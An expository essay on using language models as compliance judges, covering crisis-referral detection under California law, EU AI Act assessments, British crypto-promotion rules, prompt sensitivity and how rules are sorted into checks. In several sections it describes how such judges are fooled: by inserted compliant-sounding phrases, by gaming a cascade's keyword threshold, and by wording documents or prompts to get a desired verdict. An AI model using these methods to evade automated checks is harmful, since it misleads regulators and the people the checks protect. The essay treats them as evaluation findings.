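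Suppose a user writes, "My sister told me she wants to die." Under the policy above, the correct answer is 0. If the operator deletes "worry about someone else" and changes "the user's own thoughts" to "anyone's thoughts", the correct answer becomes 1. Making the same change to a trained classifier would normally take new labelled examples and another round of training. Because the policy is so easy to edit, someone can also settle a legal question in one line of a prompt. SB 243 requires a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation", which doesn't clearly cover a message about the user's sister.

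The model may not follow the edit. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting from a policy only the rule each text violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this work, did so in only 36%. In the other cases, it kept flagging text that no remaining rule prohibited, presumably because of what it had learned in training.

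Editing a policy can also change verdicts unintentionally. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o mini classify users' playlist requests under several versions of one moderation policy. The model was right 78.9% of the time under a version with altered punctuation and 79.0% under a more concise version, but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. An operator that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that tidying a policy had changed who saw a helpline. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

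Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written prompt can't guarantee how a model behaves, because the developer's instructions take priority over the operator's and users can manipulate the model with their messages. They want model judges only to assist human moderators, since a model can't take responsibility for a decision and people need a way to appeal. Requiring a human decision seems excessive for a helpline message but reasonable for anything that locks a user out.

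### How accurate prompted judges are

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. The models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right, so accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these figures. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46%. On two simpler tests, the models' F1 scores were between 0.79 and 0.83. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

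Language models can also write the policy prompt. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models draft prompts from the design documents of two workplace assistants, and security engineers reviewed the drafts. GPT-4o then applied the prompts correctly 68% to 73% of the time. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first defence if people review the ambiguous cases.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 7,533 harmless and harmful user requests and chatbot responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with a policy, had an F1 of 0.89 on requests, compared with 0.75 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. But DeepSeek also wrongly flagged more of the safe requests, 8.6% against 5.1%. The test deliberately included borderline cases, so error rates are probably lower in everyday use. They would need to be much lower, because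 almost all everyday conversations are safe.

### One million conversations

Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of one million conversations. A judge catches 95% of these, which is its sensitivity (another word for recall), and correctly passes 99% of the others, which is its specificity. Then:

- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- wrong flags: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- precision: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

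The judge classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but only about 9% of its flags are correct. Safe conversations are so common that a 1% error rate among them produces ten times as many flags as the real cases do.

Precision therefore depends on who uses the chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 random sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them, or 1%. At that rate, the same judge would make 9,500 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones per million conversations, a precision of 49%. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, the judge can wrongly flag at most about one in 9,500 safe conversations to reach 90% precision.

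If a flag only makes the chatbot show a helpline, which is the response SB 243 requires, a precision of 9% may be good enough. The message reaches 950 of the 1,000 people who need it and appears unnecessarily in 1% of the other conversations. The operator might accept more false flags to reach some of the remaining 50 people.

An operator could show the helpline permanently to everyone, as it can with the AI notice. But people would soon stop noticing it, and a court might not accept a permanent banner as a response to what a user expressed. The banner also wouldn't stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

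Severe responses need much better evidence. If the operator ended the chat or called the police after every flag, it would do this to 9,990 people who had expressed no suicidal thoughts. Ending the chat could also hurt the 950 who had, because they would lose the conversation just after confiding in the chatbot.

A second check that confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones would leave 855 real cases and about 500 false alarms, so 63% of the confirmed flags would be right. A second model may do worse than this, because a conversation that misled the first model can mislead the second too. Human reviewers who spent five minutes on each of the original flags would need more than 900 hours, and a person in immediate danger can't wait for their review.

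An operator could also set a low threshold for showing a helpline and a high one for any severe measure, but this requires a judge with graded scores. Software can derive a score from the probability that a model assigns to its verdict. Models that reason before answering usually give the verdict a probability near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes little. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that the model flagged at most 5% of safe items, and measured how many harmful ones it still caught.

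| Model | Reads a written policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | No | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Yes | 40.4% | 65.7% |

On self-harm, Iris Content Guard caught 75% of harmful requests and 93% of harmful responses, while the best of the other models caught 69% and 51%. The company Reflection built both Iris and the test, so the test may favour its model. Iris gives operators adjustable scores, but it learned its 14 categories in training, so operators can't change the policy by editing a sentence. The test also measures violations of a content policy, whereas a user who confides a wish to die needs the referral even if the message violates no policy.

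### What operators disclose

SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their protocol, but not how often it works. From July 2027 they must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports. A counter can produce this number once the operator decides whether showing one user the same helpline five times counts as one referral or five.

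The number of referrals is a poor measure of success. In the example of one million conversations, the operator would report 10,940 referrals. If the judge's specificity fell to 95%, the operator would report 50,900 without reaching any more people in need. Apart from this count, the report may contain only descriptions of the operator's protocols, so the office won't learn how many users the chatbot had or how many cases it missed.

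The law also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define that term. An operator could gather evidence by comparing its judge's ratings with those of clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which clinicians and language models rated how a chatbot handled suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations.

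The audit of Ash went further by using real conversations. A language model screened 20,000 sessions for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the sessions it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 missed cases. But Ash's conversational model can offer crisis resources without a flag from the classifier, and *Beyond Simulations* estimates that the classifier and the model both failed in only three to six sessions. The random sample of 600 contained no such failure, but a sample that small would probably miss a problem this rare.

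A chatbot can also offer a helpline and still respond badly. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), practising therapists helped assess only one model, the open-source OLMo-2-32b. It seemed to withdraw as users disclosed more signs of risk, and it often failed to acknowledge what they had said. A check that looks only for a helpline number would pass a chatbot that gives the number and then changes the subject, which someone who has just confided in it may take as a rejection.

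### Crisis responses and audits under Adam's Law

SB 243 requires the same referral whether a user mentions a passing thought or an immediate plan. From July 2027, Adam's Law adds a stronger response for children. If an operator concludes that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line such as the US national line, 988, or do both.

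Imminent threats are rarer than suicidal thoughts, so a judge with the same error rates would be wrong even more often when it flags one. An unnecessary button for calling 988 does little harm, but an unnecessary message to a parent could frighten a family and expose what a child said in confidence. The law excludes notification where it would risk serious harm to the child, but an operator can seldom tell from a chat whether a parent is dangerous. Operators therefore have good reason to choose the crisis line, which is enough to satisfy this duty.

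Adam's Law also lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. It restores the independent audits that were dropped from SB 243. Existing chatbots need a first audit by January 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may excuse many companies that specialise in companions. The auditor must describe how the operator tested its safeguards. That description could reveal information missing from the yearly count, such as how many cases the model-based judge misses in a sample labelled by clinicians, but the operator has to publish only a high-level summary.

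## Language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act and British financial rules

Researchers have tested model-based judges on whether an AI system's risk management is adequate under the EU AI Act and whether an advertisement is fair under the rules of Britain's financial regulator. A judge that looks for suicidal thoughts has to work out what one person meant, but these judges also have to apply a standard on which qualified lawyers may disagree.

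### Fictional systems, scored by lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026; first version released October 2025) tested whether language models reach the same conclusions as legal experts about compliance with the AI Act. Providers publish little or no technical documentation of real systems, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The systems had eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam monitoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt addressed Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15.

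GPT-4.1 mini first described a system, then devised a subtle way for the system to violate the article, and finally wrote documentation that showed the violation without stating it. For a third of the excerpts, the researchers steered the model towards a compliant system instead.

Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student scored the results. Three of them read each excerpt, rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and gave their reasons. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per excerpt. The experts could look things up but not use a language model.

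One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Its training data came mostly from wealthy central districts. The outer districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated their risk by 17% on average. The provider had only partly corrected this and warned users about it in the manual. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data. The experts gave the system scores of 2, 3 and 3. The one who gave it a 2 explained that Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements, so it was hard to say how bad a system must be to get a 1.

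The experts often disagreed more than this. Marino and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two assessors and for scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.651, which they call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who scored about 0.9 points below the others and one 0.6 above. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. A provider's score could therefore depend heavily on who read its documents. In the worst case, the experts gave a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5 under Article 9.

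### How closely the models matched the experts

The researchers gave ten models the same excerpts, along with the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions. They compared each model's score with the median of the three expert scores, using a weighted kappa in which a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as the median | Higher | Lower |
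|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. It gave the traffic system a 3, for much the same reasons as the experts. The weaker models tended to score systems too high, which is more dangerous than scoring them too low if nobody checks the systems that pass. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", it gave lower scores, but often to the wrong systems, and its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. Without the text of the article, its kappa fell to 0.654.

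Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the model judges compliance better than the experts. The experts' figure compares individuals with each other, while Gemini's compares the model with the experts' median, which removes most individual quirks. For the credit-scoring system with scores of 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would match it exactly even though one expert gave a 1.

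In a fairer test from the same paper, a model passes if it agrees with the remaining experts at least about as well as the expert it would replace. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the benchmark may not show how much better the new ones are. Once a model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, a higher score may only mean that it has learned these six experts' preferences. The right answers may also change when the missing technical standards are published.

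Legal specialisation did not help much. Saul-54B, a model trained further on legal texts, scored 0.596, below every general-purpose model in the test. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act to three general-purpose assistants and five built for regulatory work. They concluded that specialist development alone does not guarantee better performance. Their benchmark tests knowledge of the Act, which a judge needs, but not the ability to assess a system against it.

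### The document and the system

A judge in this test has only the provider's documentation, so it cannot check whether the safeguards described there work in practice.

The benchmark's documents are also unusually candid. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to devise violations, they ruled out any that consisted of lies or omissions in the documentation. This suits a test of legal reasoning, because an expert cannot assess a fact the documents leave out. But a real provider whose data came mostly from wealthy districts might not have counted the reports from elsewhere, or might prefer not to publish the figure. The scores therefore measure how well a model assesses an honest and fairly complete account.

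Human assessors have the same difficulty with a misleading document, but they can ask questions. Compliance specialists told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve long discussions among lawyers, engineers and regulators. Assessors may also examine source code or interview staff. A model could do some of this if it had access to the system, but the benchmark gives it only one document and one chance to answer. Marino and colleagues also warn that providers could write their documentation to get a better assessment from a model.

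### Two British principles

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests what happens when a text is written to get a favorable verdict from the model judging it. The benchmark, Principle-Bench, contains 168 fictional promotions for cryptoassets such as Bitcoin. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires such promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Its Consumer Duty also requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Both requirements are standards, and a promotion can carry every required warning and still mislead people.

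Sarkar compared four kinds of check:

- Keyword counting adds up phrases associated with good and bad promotions.
- Text-similarity models convert the promotion and a set of example phrases into lists of numbers, and measure whether the promotion is closer to the good examples or the bad ones.
- A model-based judge, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b, reads the principle, the examples and the promotion.
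- A cascade starts with keyword counting and escalates a case to the judge if the keyword score falls between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy on ordinary promotions | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword counting | 52% | 54% |
| Each of three text-similarity models | 50% | 50% |
| Model-based judge | 96% | 74% |
| Cascade | 94% | 67% |

Keyword counting and text similarity were nearly useless, since guessing would get about 50%. Fairness depends on how the parts of a promotion fit together, and counting phrases can't detect when a prominent promise of high returns undermines a risk warning at the bottom.

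The judge's figures need some caution. The same model wrote the promotions, which may have made them easier for the judge to classify. Each promotion's correct label was whichever kind the model had been told to write, compliant or non-compliant. Sarkar published fixed criteria before scoring anything, but no outside expert checked the labels. Sarkar also excluded between 7% and 16% of the ordinary cases because the software couldn't read the judge's answers. A company using this judge would need a way to handle such cases.

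### Promotions written to please the judge

Sarkar then added phrases to 28 promotions that pointed towards the wrong verdict, such as compliant-sounding claims in a promotion that still broke the rules. The judge's accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 74% to 27%, well below chance, but its accuracy on the "fair, clear and not misleading" rule stayed at 92%.

Sarkar attributes the difference to the kinds of claims a promotion can make about each principle. Compliance with the Consumer Duty depends partly on facts about the customers and the product, which a promotion can simply assert, and the judge gave such assertions too much weight. Whether a text is clear and balanced depends more on the text itself, so the judge can check a claim of balance against the rest of the text. If this explanation is right, judges may make the same mistake with the technical documents in AIReg-Bench, which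 also consist largely of a provider's assertions about facts outside the text.

The sample is small (the 27% is probably four correct answers out of fifteen), and the judge is an open model from 2025 that is far weaker than the best current ones. Sarkar also ran a judge from another model family, Kimi K2.6. Agreement between the two judges on the altered Consumer Duty texts was close to chance (kappa 0.16), which Sarkar takes as evidence that the model is at fault, not the test. The low agreement suggests that the phrases affected the two models differently, but the judges had agreed only moderately on the ordinary Consumer Duty cases (0.49), so some of the disagreement may arise because the principle is vague.

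The text-similarity models did best on the altered Consumer Duty texts, with 67%. Sarkar says this is because they could not read the added phrases as evidence. But on the ordinary promotions, they scored exactly what a check would get by always giving the same answer. The 67% may only mean that two-thirds of the altered texts called for that answer.

### Why the cascade failed

The cascade did worst on the altered "fair, clear and not misleading" promotions, where the judge did best. The cascade got every case wrong, although the judge alone got 92% right.

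Suppose a misleading promotion gets a keyword score of 0.5. This is inside the uncertain range, so the cascade sends the promotion to the judge, which probably rejects it. Someone then adds several phrases from the list of good examples, and the score rises to 0.7. This is above the uncertain range, so the keyword check wrongly passes the promotion without sending it to the judge.

Passing cases to the judge when the first check is unsure works only if that check tends to be unsure when it is wrong. This may be true of honest mistakes, but not when somebody deliberately writes text to get past the check. The cascade also sent 89% of the ordinary cases to the judge, and Sarkar estimates that it would cut the average waiting time by only about 11%.

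### What recalibration fixed

The judge's stated confidence was also misleading at first. Across the two principles, it differed from the judge's actual accuracy by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points. Sarkar corrected this with Platt scaling, which converts a raw score *r* into a calibrated probability *s*:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(ar + b))

Sarkar chose the numbers *a* and *b* to fit 20 promotions with known answers. If only three in four promotions with a raw score of 0.95 are compliant, the formula should convert 0.95 into roughly 0.75. On other promotions, the average gap fell to between 4 and 10 points.

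Recalibration can also correct a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict, because it adjusts every score by the same rule. This matters for the Consumer Duty, where the judge's errors seem to have come largely from its threshold for compliance. Its scores put a randomly chosen compliant promotion and a randomly chosen non-compliant one in the right order 98% of the time, but only 74% of its verdicts were right.

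But Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If added phrases make a bad promotion score higher than a good one, it will still score higher after scaling. Sarkar also fitted the formula to ordinary promotions, so the corrected confidence is weak evidence of how often the judge is right when someone is trying to fool it.

### Rewording the question

A provider might also get a different verdict if somebody words the question differently. The most discouraging evidence comes from insurance. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short disputes, each in nine wordings. In one example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline, and the model had to say whether ordinary English speakers would consider this covered. The researchers asked "yes or no" in one wording, "no or yes" in another, and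 in others whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict with all nine wordings of the prompt. The researchers point out that a party to a dispute could try different prompts until one gave the desired answer.

This test was hard, and most of the models were weak. They included GPT-2, from 2019, and some wordings contained double negatives, which confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the simplest wording predicted the majority view of ordinary readers 83% of the time after the researchers chose the best cut-off, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

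Later studies found more stability, though none tests the best current models on a regulatory standard:

- Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, reworded questions about human rights cases without changing their meaning. Five open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of their verdicts.
- *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on labelling contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 5 to 7 of 90 labels when the researchers changed the number or order of the answers it had to give. It changed 6 to 9 when they merely repeated the same request, so the format may have had no effect beyond ordinary randomness.
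- *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. The questions were moral dilemmas, and ten pairs is a very small sample.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* found that models sometimes gave the same incorrect label in all twelve attempts. Asking a judge the same question five times and taking the majority answer will remove some random errors, but not these repeated ones.

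Changing the surrounding rules has a larger effect. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judges about 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, first separately and then all together. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

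The six judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set of rules than when they saw each rule separately. The verdict on the set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase occurs because 57 separate questions give a judge 57 chances to find a violation. But the researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule and found a statistically significant change for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. Telling the judge to go through every rule in turn helped some models and made others worse.

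The lenient verdict may be correct. Lawyers also read provisions together, and an exception in one article can allow what another seems to forbid. But a lawyer can point to the exception, while the model judge may just have examined each rule less closely. Someone who assesses a system against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act must therefore decide whether to ask about them one at a time or together, and the choice may determine whether the system passes.

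### How often experts disagree

Lawyers disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect models to be more consistent than they are. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 341 points in answers to legal research questions. On average, an attorney agreed with the majority on 83.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.644. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had kappas between 0.708 and 0.726 against the same majority. They scored higher even though the comparison favoured the attorneys, whose own grades determined the majority.

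People agree less about whether conduct complied with a policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined whether AI agents had followed the policy they were given, based on records of their actions. Human annotators agreed on 65% to 74% of cases. Automated evaluators did no better. Their weighted agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that a check that always answered "compliant" would have scored. Giving the strongest judge the policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The human labels converged only after the researchers told the annotators to consider just the outcome. That was an easier but different question, because an agent can reach the right outcome in a way the policy forbids.

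Some disagreements have no correct resolution. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) collects hard legal questions by looking for appeals in which a judge dissented, on the reasonable assumption that appeal judges are competent and trying to get the law right. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, and notes that his question assumes there is one correct answer. If half of ordinary speakers would call a trampoline landscaping and half would not, a model that confidently says "yes" hides this split, which is the most important fact about the word.

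*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites research in which models accurately reproduced the answers of 2,835 people to questions about ordinary meaning, and argues that lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to rely on the model. Sarkar's results partly support this, because recalibration made the judge's confidence informative on ordinary cases. A judge that reported "two of three experts would probably pass this" would also be more useful than one that reported only a pass.

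### The case for automated compliance

Even an imperfect judge may be worthwhile if it makes compliance much cheaper. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will soon do much of the work that regulation requires. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that lower compliance costs would make the choice easier. These costs can be large. California, for example, estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion.

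They expect AI agents to test models, watch for security incidents, follow changes in the law and turn them into company procedures, and write the required reports. They also recognise that an agent can't guard a data centre or shorten a legally required waiting period.

Their most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", which would keep a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work. Their example, which uses illustrative figures, is a law against exporting the most dangerous AI models without permission. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool existed to identify those models. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could review.

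None of the judges in these tests comes near a 1% error rate. Better models may reach it on questions with clear answers. But nobody can certify that a tool meets that rate for a standard such as "appropriate" accuracy, because the experts who supply the right answers disagree far more than 1% of the time. The trigger would therefore work best for requirements that legislators have already made fairly precise. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that triggers would be hard to design and that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools.

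Their argument is stronger for the work that supports a verdict than for the verdict itself. An agent that gathers test results, detects a missing record or drafts a report saves money even if a person makes the final decision.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools. Regulators might inspect these companies less often, or presume they complied unless someone proved otherwise. A statute could go further and treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims. They would deny this protection to a company that misled the tool, and say that the tools should ideally resist manipulation. Sarkar's results show why that condition matters. Someone would also have to examine the actual system to discover that the company had misdescribed it, and fewer inspections would make this less likely.

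### Reasons that a company can contest

A company that fails an assessment needs to know why, so that it can fix the problem or dispute the decision. If the regulator presumes that a company complied, people harmed by the company's system need reasons too, because they have to rebut the presumption.

The reasons a language model gives may have little to do with its verdict. Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal authority the model had to apply. For example, they might ask whether reading a prisoner's medical letters violated the right to private life, and then whether it violated the ban on torture. Seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. But on the human rights cases and a set of US Supreme Court opinions, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time.

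An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both provisions or neither. In another test, the researchers changed the name of a precedent but not the text around it, so a sensible reader might well give the same answer. The results still show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the law determined the outcome. A company that refuted the cited reason might find that the judge reached the same verdict for a different reason.

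Sarkar built an alternative that gives exact reasons for its scores. It scores a promotion by comparing it with example phrases, so anyone can remove an example and recalculate the score. A company could object to a particular example and prove how much it changed the result. However, this method uses the keyword and text-similarity checks that performed little better than guessing. The language-model judge was far more accurate but could explain its decisions only in prose.

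Australian law requires large companies to publish statements on how they address modern slavery, and reviewers have far more statements than they can read. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check sentences from these statements against nine criteria and to show how it applied each rule. During training, a second model scored how faithfully the reasoning followed the rules. The researchers treat this reasoning as a draft for a human reviewer, who makes the final decision, and do not assume that it reveals how the model reached its answer.

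The small model's average F1 was 0.64, slightly above the much larger GPT-4o's 0.62, but it still made many mistakes. Five volunteers preferred its explanations in 74% of comparisons. Only two of them knew anything about modern slavery compliance, and the study didn't measure whether the explanations helped reviewers catch errors.

In one error, the model accepted a statement as properly approved because it said that the boards of three related companies had approved it, but the experts' label was "no". The second model flagged that the reasoning skipped the special conditions for joint statements. A reviewer could find the same gap by comparing the model's written steps with the rule. The companies could also use those steps to argue that approval by all three boards was enough, which would be hard to do with only a score.

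Human officials may not fully understand their own decisions either. But when an official gives a reason, an appeal body can check whether the facts support it and the law allows it, and can overturn the decision if either check fails. A model's reasons can allow the same kind of review if someone with authority over the verdict has to read the company's reply.

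## Deciding which requirements need a judge

A company can contest a judge's reasons only if a judge considered the question. In a system that also uses fixed rules, a person or a program must first decide which kind of check each requirement needs. If that decision is wrong, the system may report that a company met a standard that was never assessed.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can decide which requirements need a judge. In Rhodes's example, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline only takes arithmetic on two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement, because it depends on how much the conflict could matter to a client. The system therefore has to split the requirement into predicates and classify each as mechanical or a judgement. A predicate is mechanical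 if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation.

### What sorting errors cost

Suppose the system treats "material" as mechanical, which Rhodes calls over-claiming. A fixed rule might then pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, so an adviser could disclose a trivial conflict and leave out a serious one. The log would show an ordinary pass, and the error would recur in every similar case.

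Under-claiming is the opposite error, such as paying for a model call to compare two dates. A firm can notice this on its bill. In *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), a set of model judges took 139 seconds and cost two cents, on average, to assess the record of one customer-service conversation. Some of the rules they checked were mechanical, such as a ban on messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. The cost is low, but no agent could wait 139 seconds before every action.

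Using a model judge for requirements that code could check can also cause wrong verdicts. *NOMOS* (2026) compared coded checks on agents' tool calls with a model judge and found that the judge had misapplied mechanical clauses in 30 of the 77 cases where the two disagreed. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) gives an example in which code caught a missed time limit that a language model had overlooked.

Sorting errors multiply because a system handles a rule correctly only if it sorts all of the rule's predicates correctly. If a model sorts each predicate correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it sorts ten correctly is

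0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About four in ten such rules would contain at least one error. Some errors would only waste a model call, but a single over-claimed predicate can make the whole rule pass when it should fail.

### Four models and 832 predicates

Rhodes collected 832 predicates from six sources. Two sources supplied clear cases, with 120 instructions that code can verify and 80 open-ended questions whose answers only a judge can assess. Another 328 predicates were synthetic, with known answers. The rest came from real rules: 175 from the AI Act, 56 from guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and 73 from the rules of a credit agent already in use. Four models independently labelled each predicate as mechanical or a judgement.

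On the clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.99. On the regulatory text from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the AI Act's predicates and 52% of FINRA's.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had the lowest kappa of any pair. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 regulatory predicates mechanical, while Llama labeled 145 mechanical, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models gave the same label to 123 predicates, or 53%, compared with 42% expected by chance. They seem to have judged similar predicates to be the most mechanical, but GPT-4o applied the label much more strictly.

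On the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o classified 62 of the 73 predicates as mechanical and Llama only 48, so a cautious firm can't assume that GPT-4o will always be the stricter model.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgements called mechanical | Regulatory text: mechanical predicates called judgements | Agent's rules: judgements called mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
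| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulatory text. Rhodes attributes this to the rules naming data fields, which makes them look mechanical. A rule that mentions a field called "customer_consent_logged" seems to need only a lookup, even if deciding whether the customer consented takes judgement.

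The percentages for the agent's rules are unreliable because they rest on only 24 judgement predicates, and the agent's developers had assigned 20 of those to both code and a judge. Rhodes counted these 20 as judgements. If they are counted as mechanical instead, only four judgements remain, and GPT-4o got three of them wrong while Opus got one wrong. A predicate that needs both kinds of check probably contains two conditions that should have been separated.

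For the regulatory text, a language model supplied the answers that Rhodes treated as correct, so Rhodes also had a person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's labels. The models again disagreed with each other, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48. Measured against the person's labels, all four were mostly too cautious: they labelled 45% to 85% of the mechanical rules as judgements, but only 3% to 18% of the judgements as mechanical. Whole rules are less often mechanical than single predicates, which may explain why this result differs from the earlier one. Even so, the evidence that models over-claim on real regulation is weaker than the evidence that they disagree about it.

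These models are far behind the best current ones. Rhodes later added a small model, with 14 billion parameters, trained to reason before answering. It classified 92% of the judgements in the agent's rules as mechanical, but also 30% of the open-ended questions, most often those about mathematics and science. Rhodes suspects that the model learned in training to treat these subjects as having checkable answers, and wrongly extended this to the quality of an explanation. The result shows that reasoning doesn't necessarily help, but a model this small can't show how well a leading one would do.

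### Why detailed instructions raised agreement more than accuracy

The models might have disagreed because their instructions were too vague, so Rhodes wrote longer instructions with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of predicates on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA.

The longer instructions led the models to agree unanimously on 71 regulatory predicates they had disagreed on under the short instructions. Their shared answer was correct for 41 of the 71 (58%), compared with 35 (49%) for a majority vote under the short instructions. Labeling every predicate mechanical would have scored 75%.

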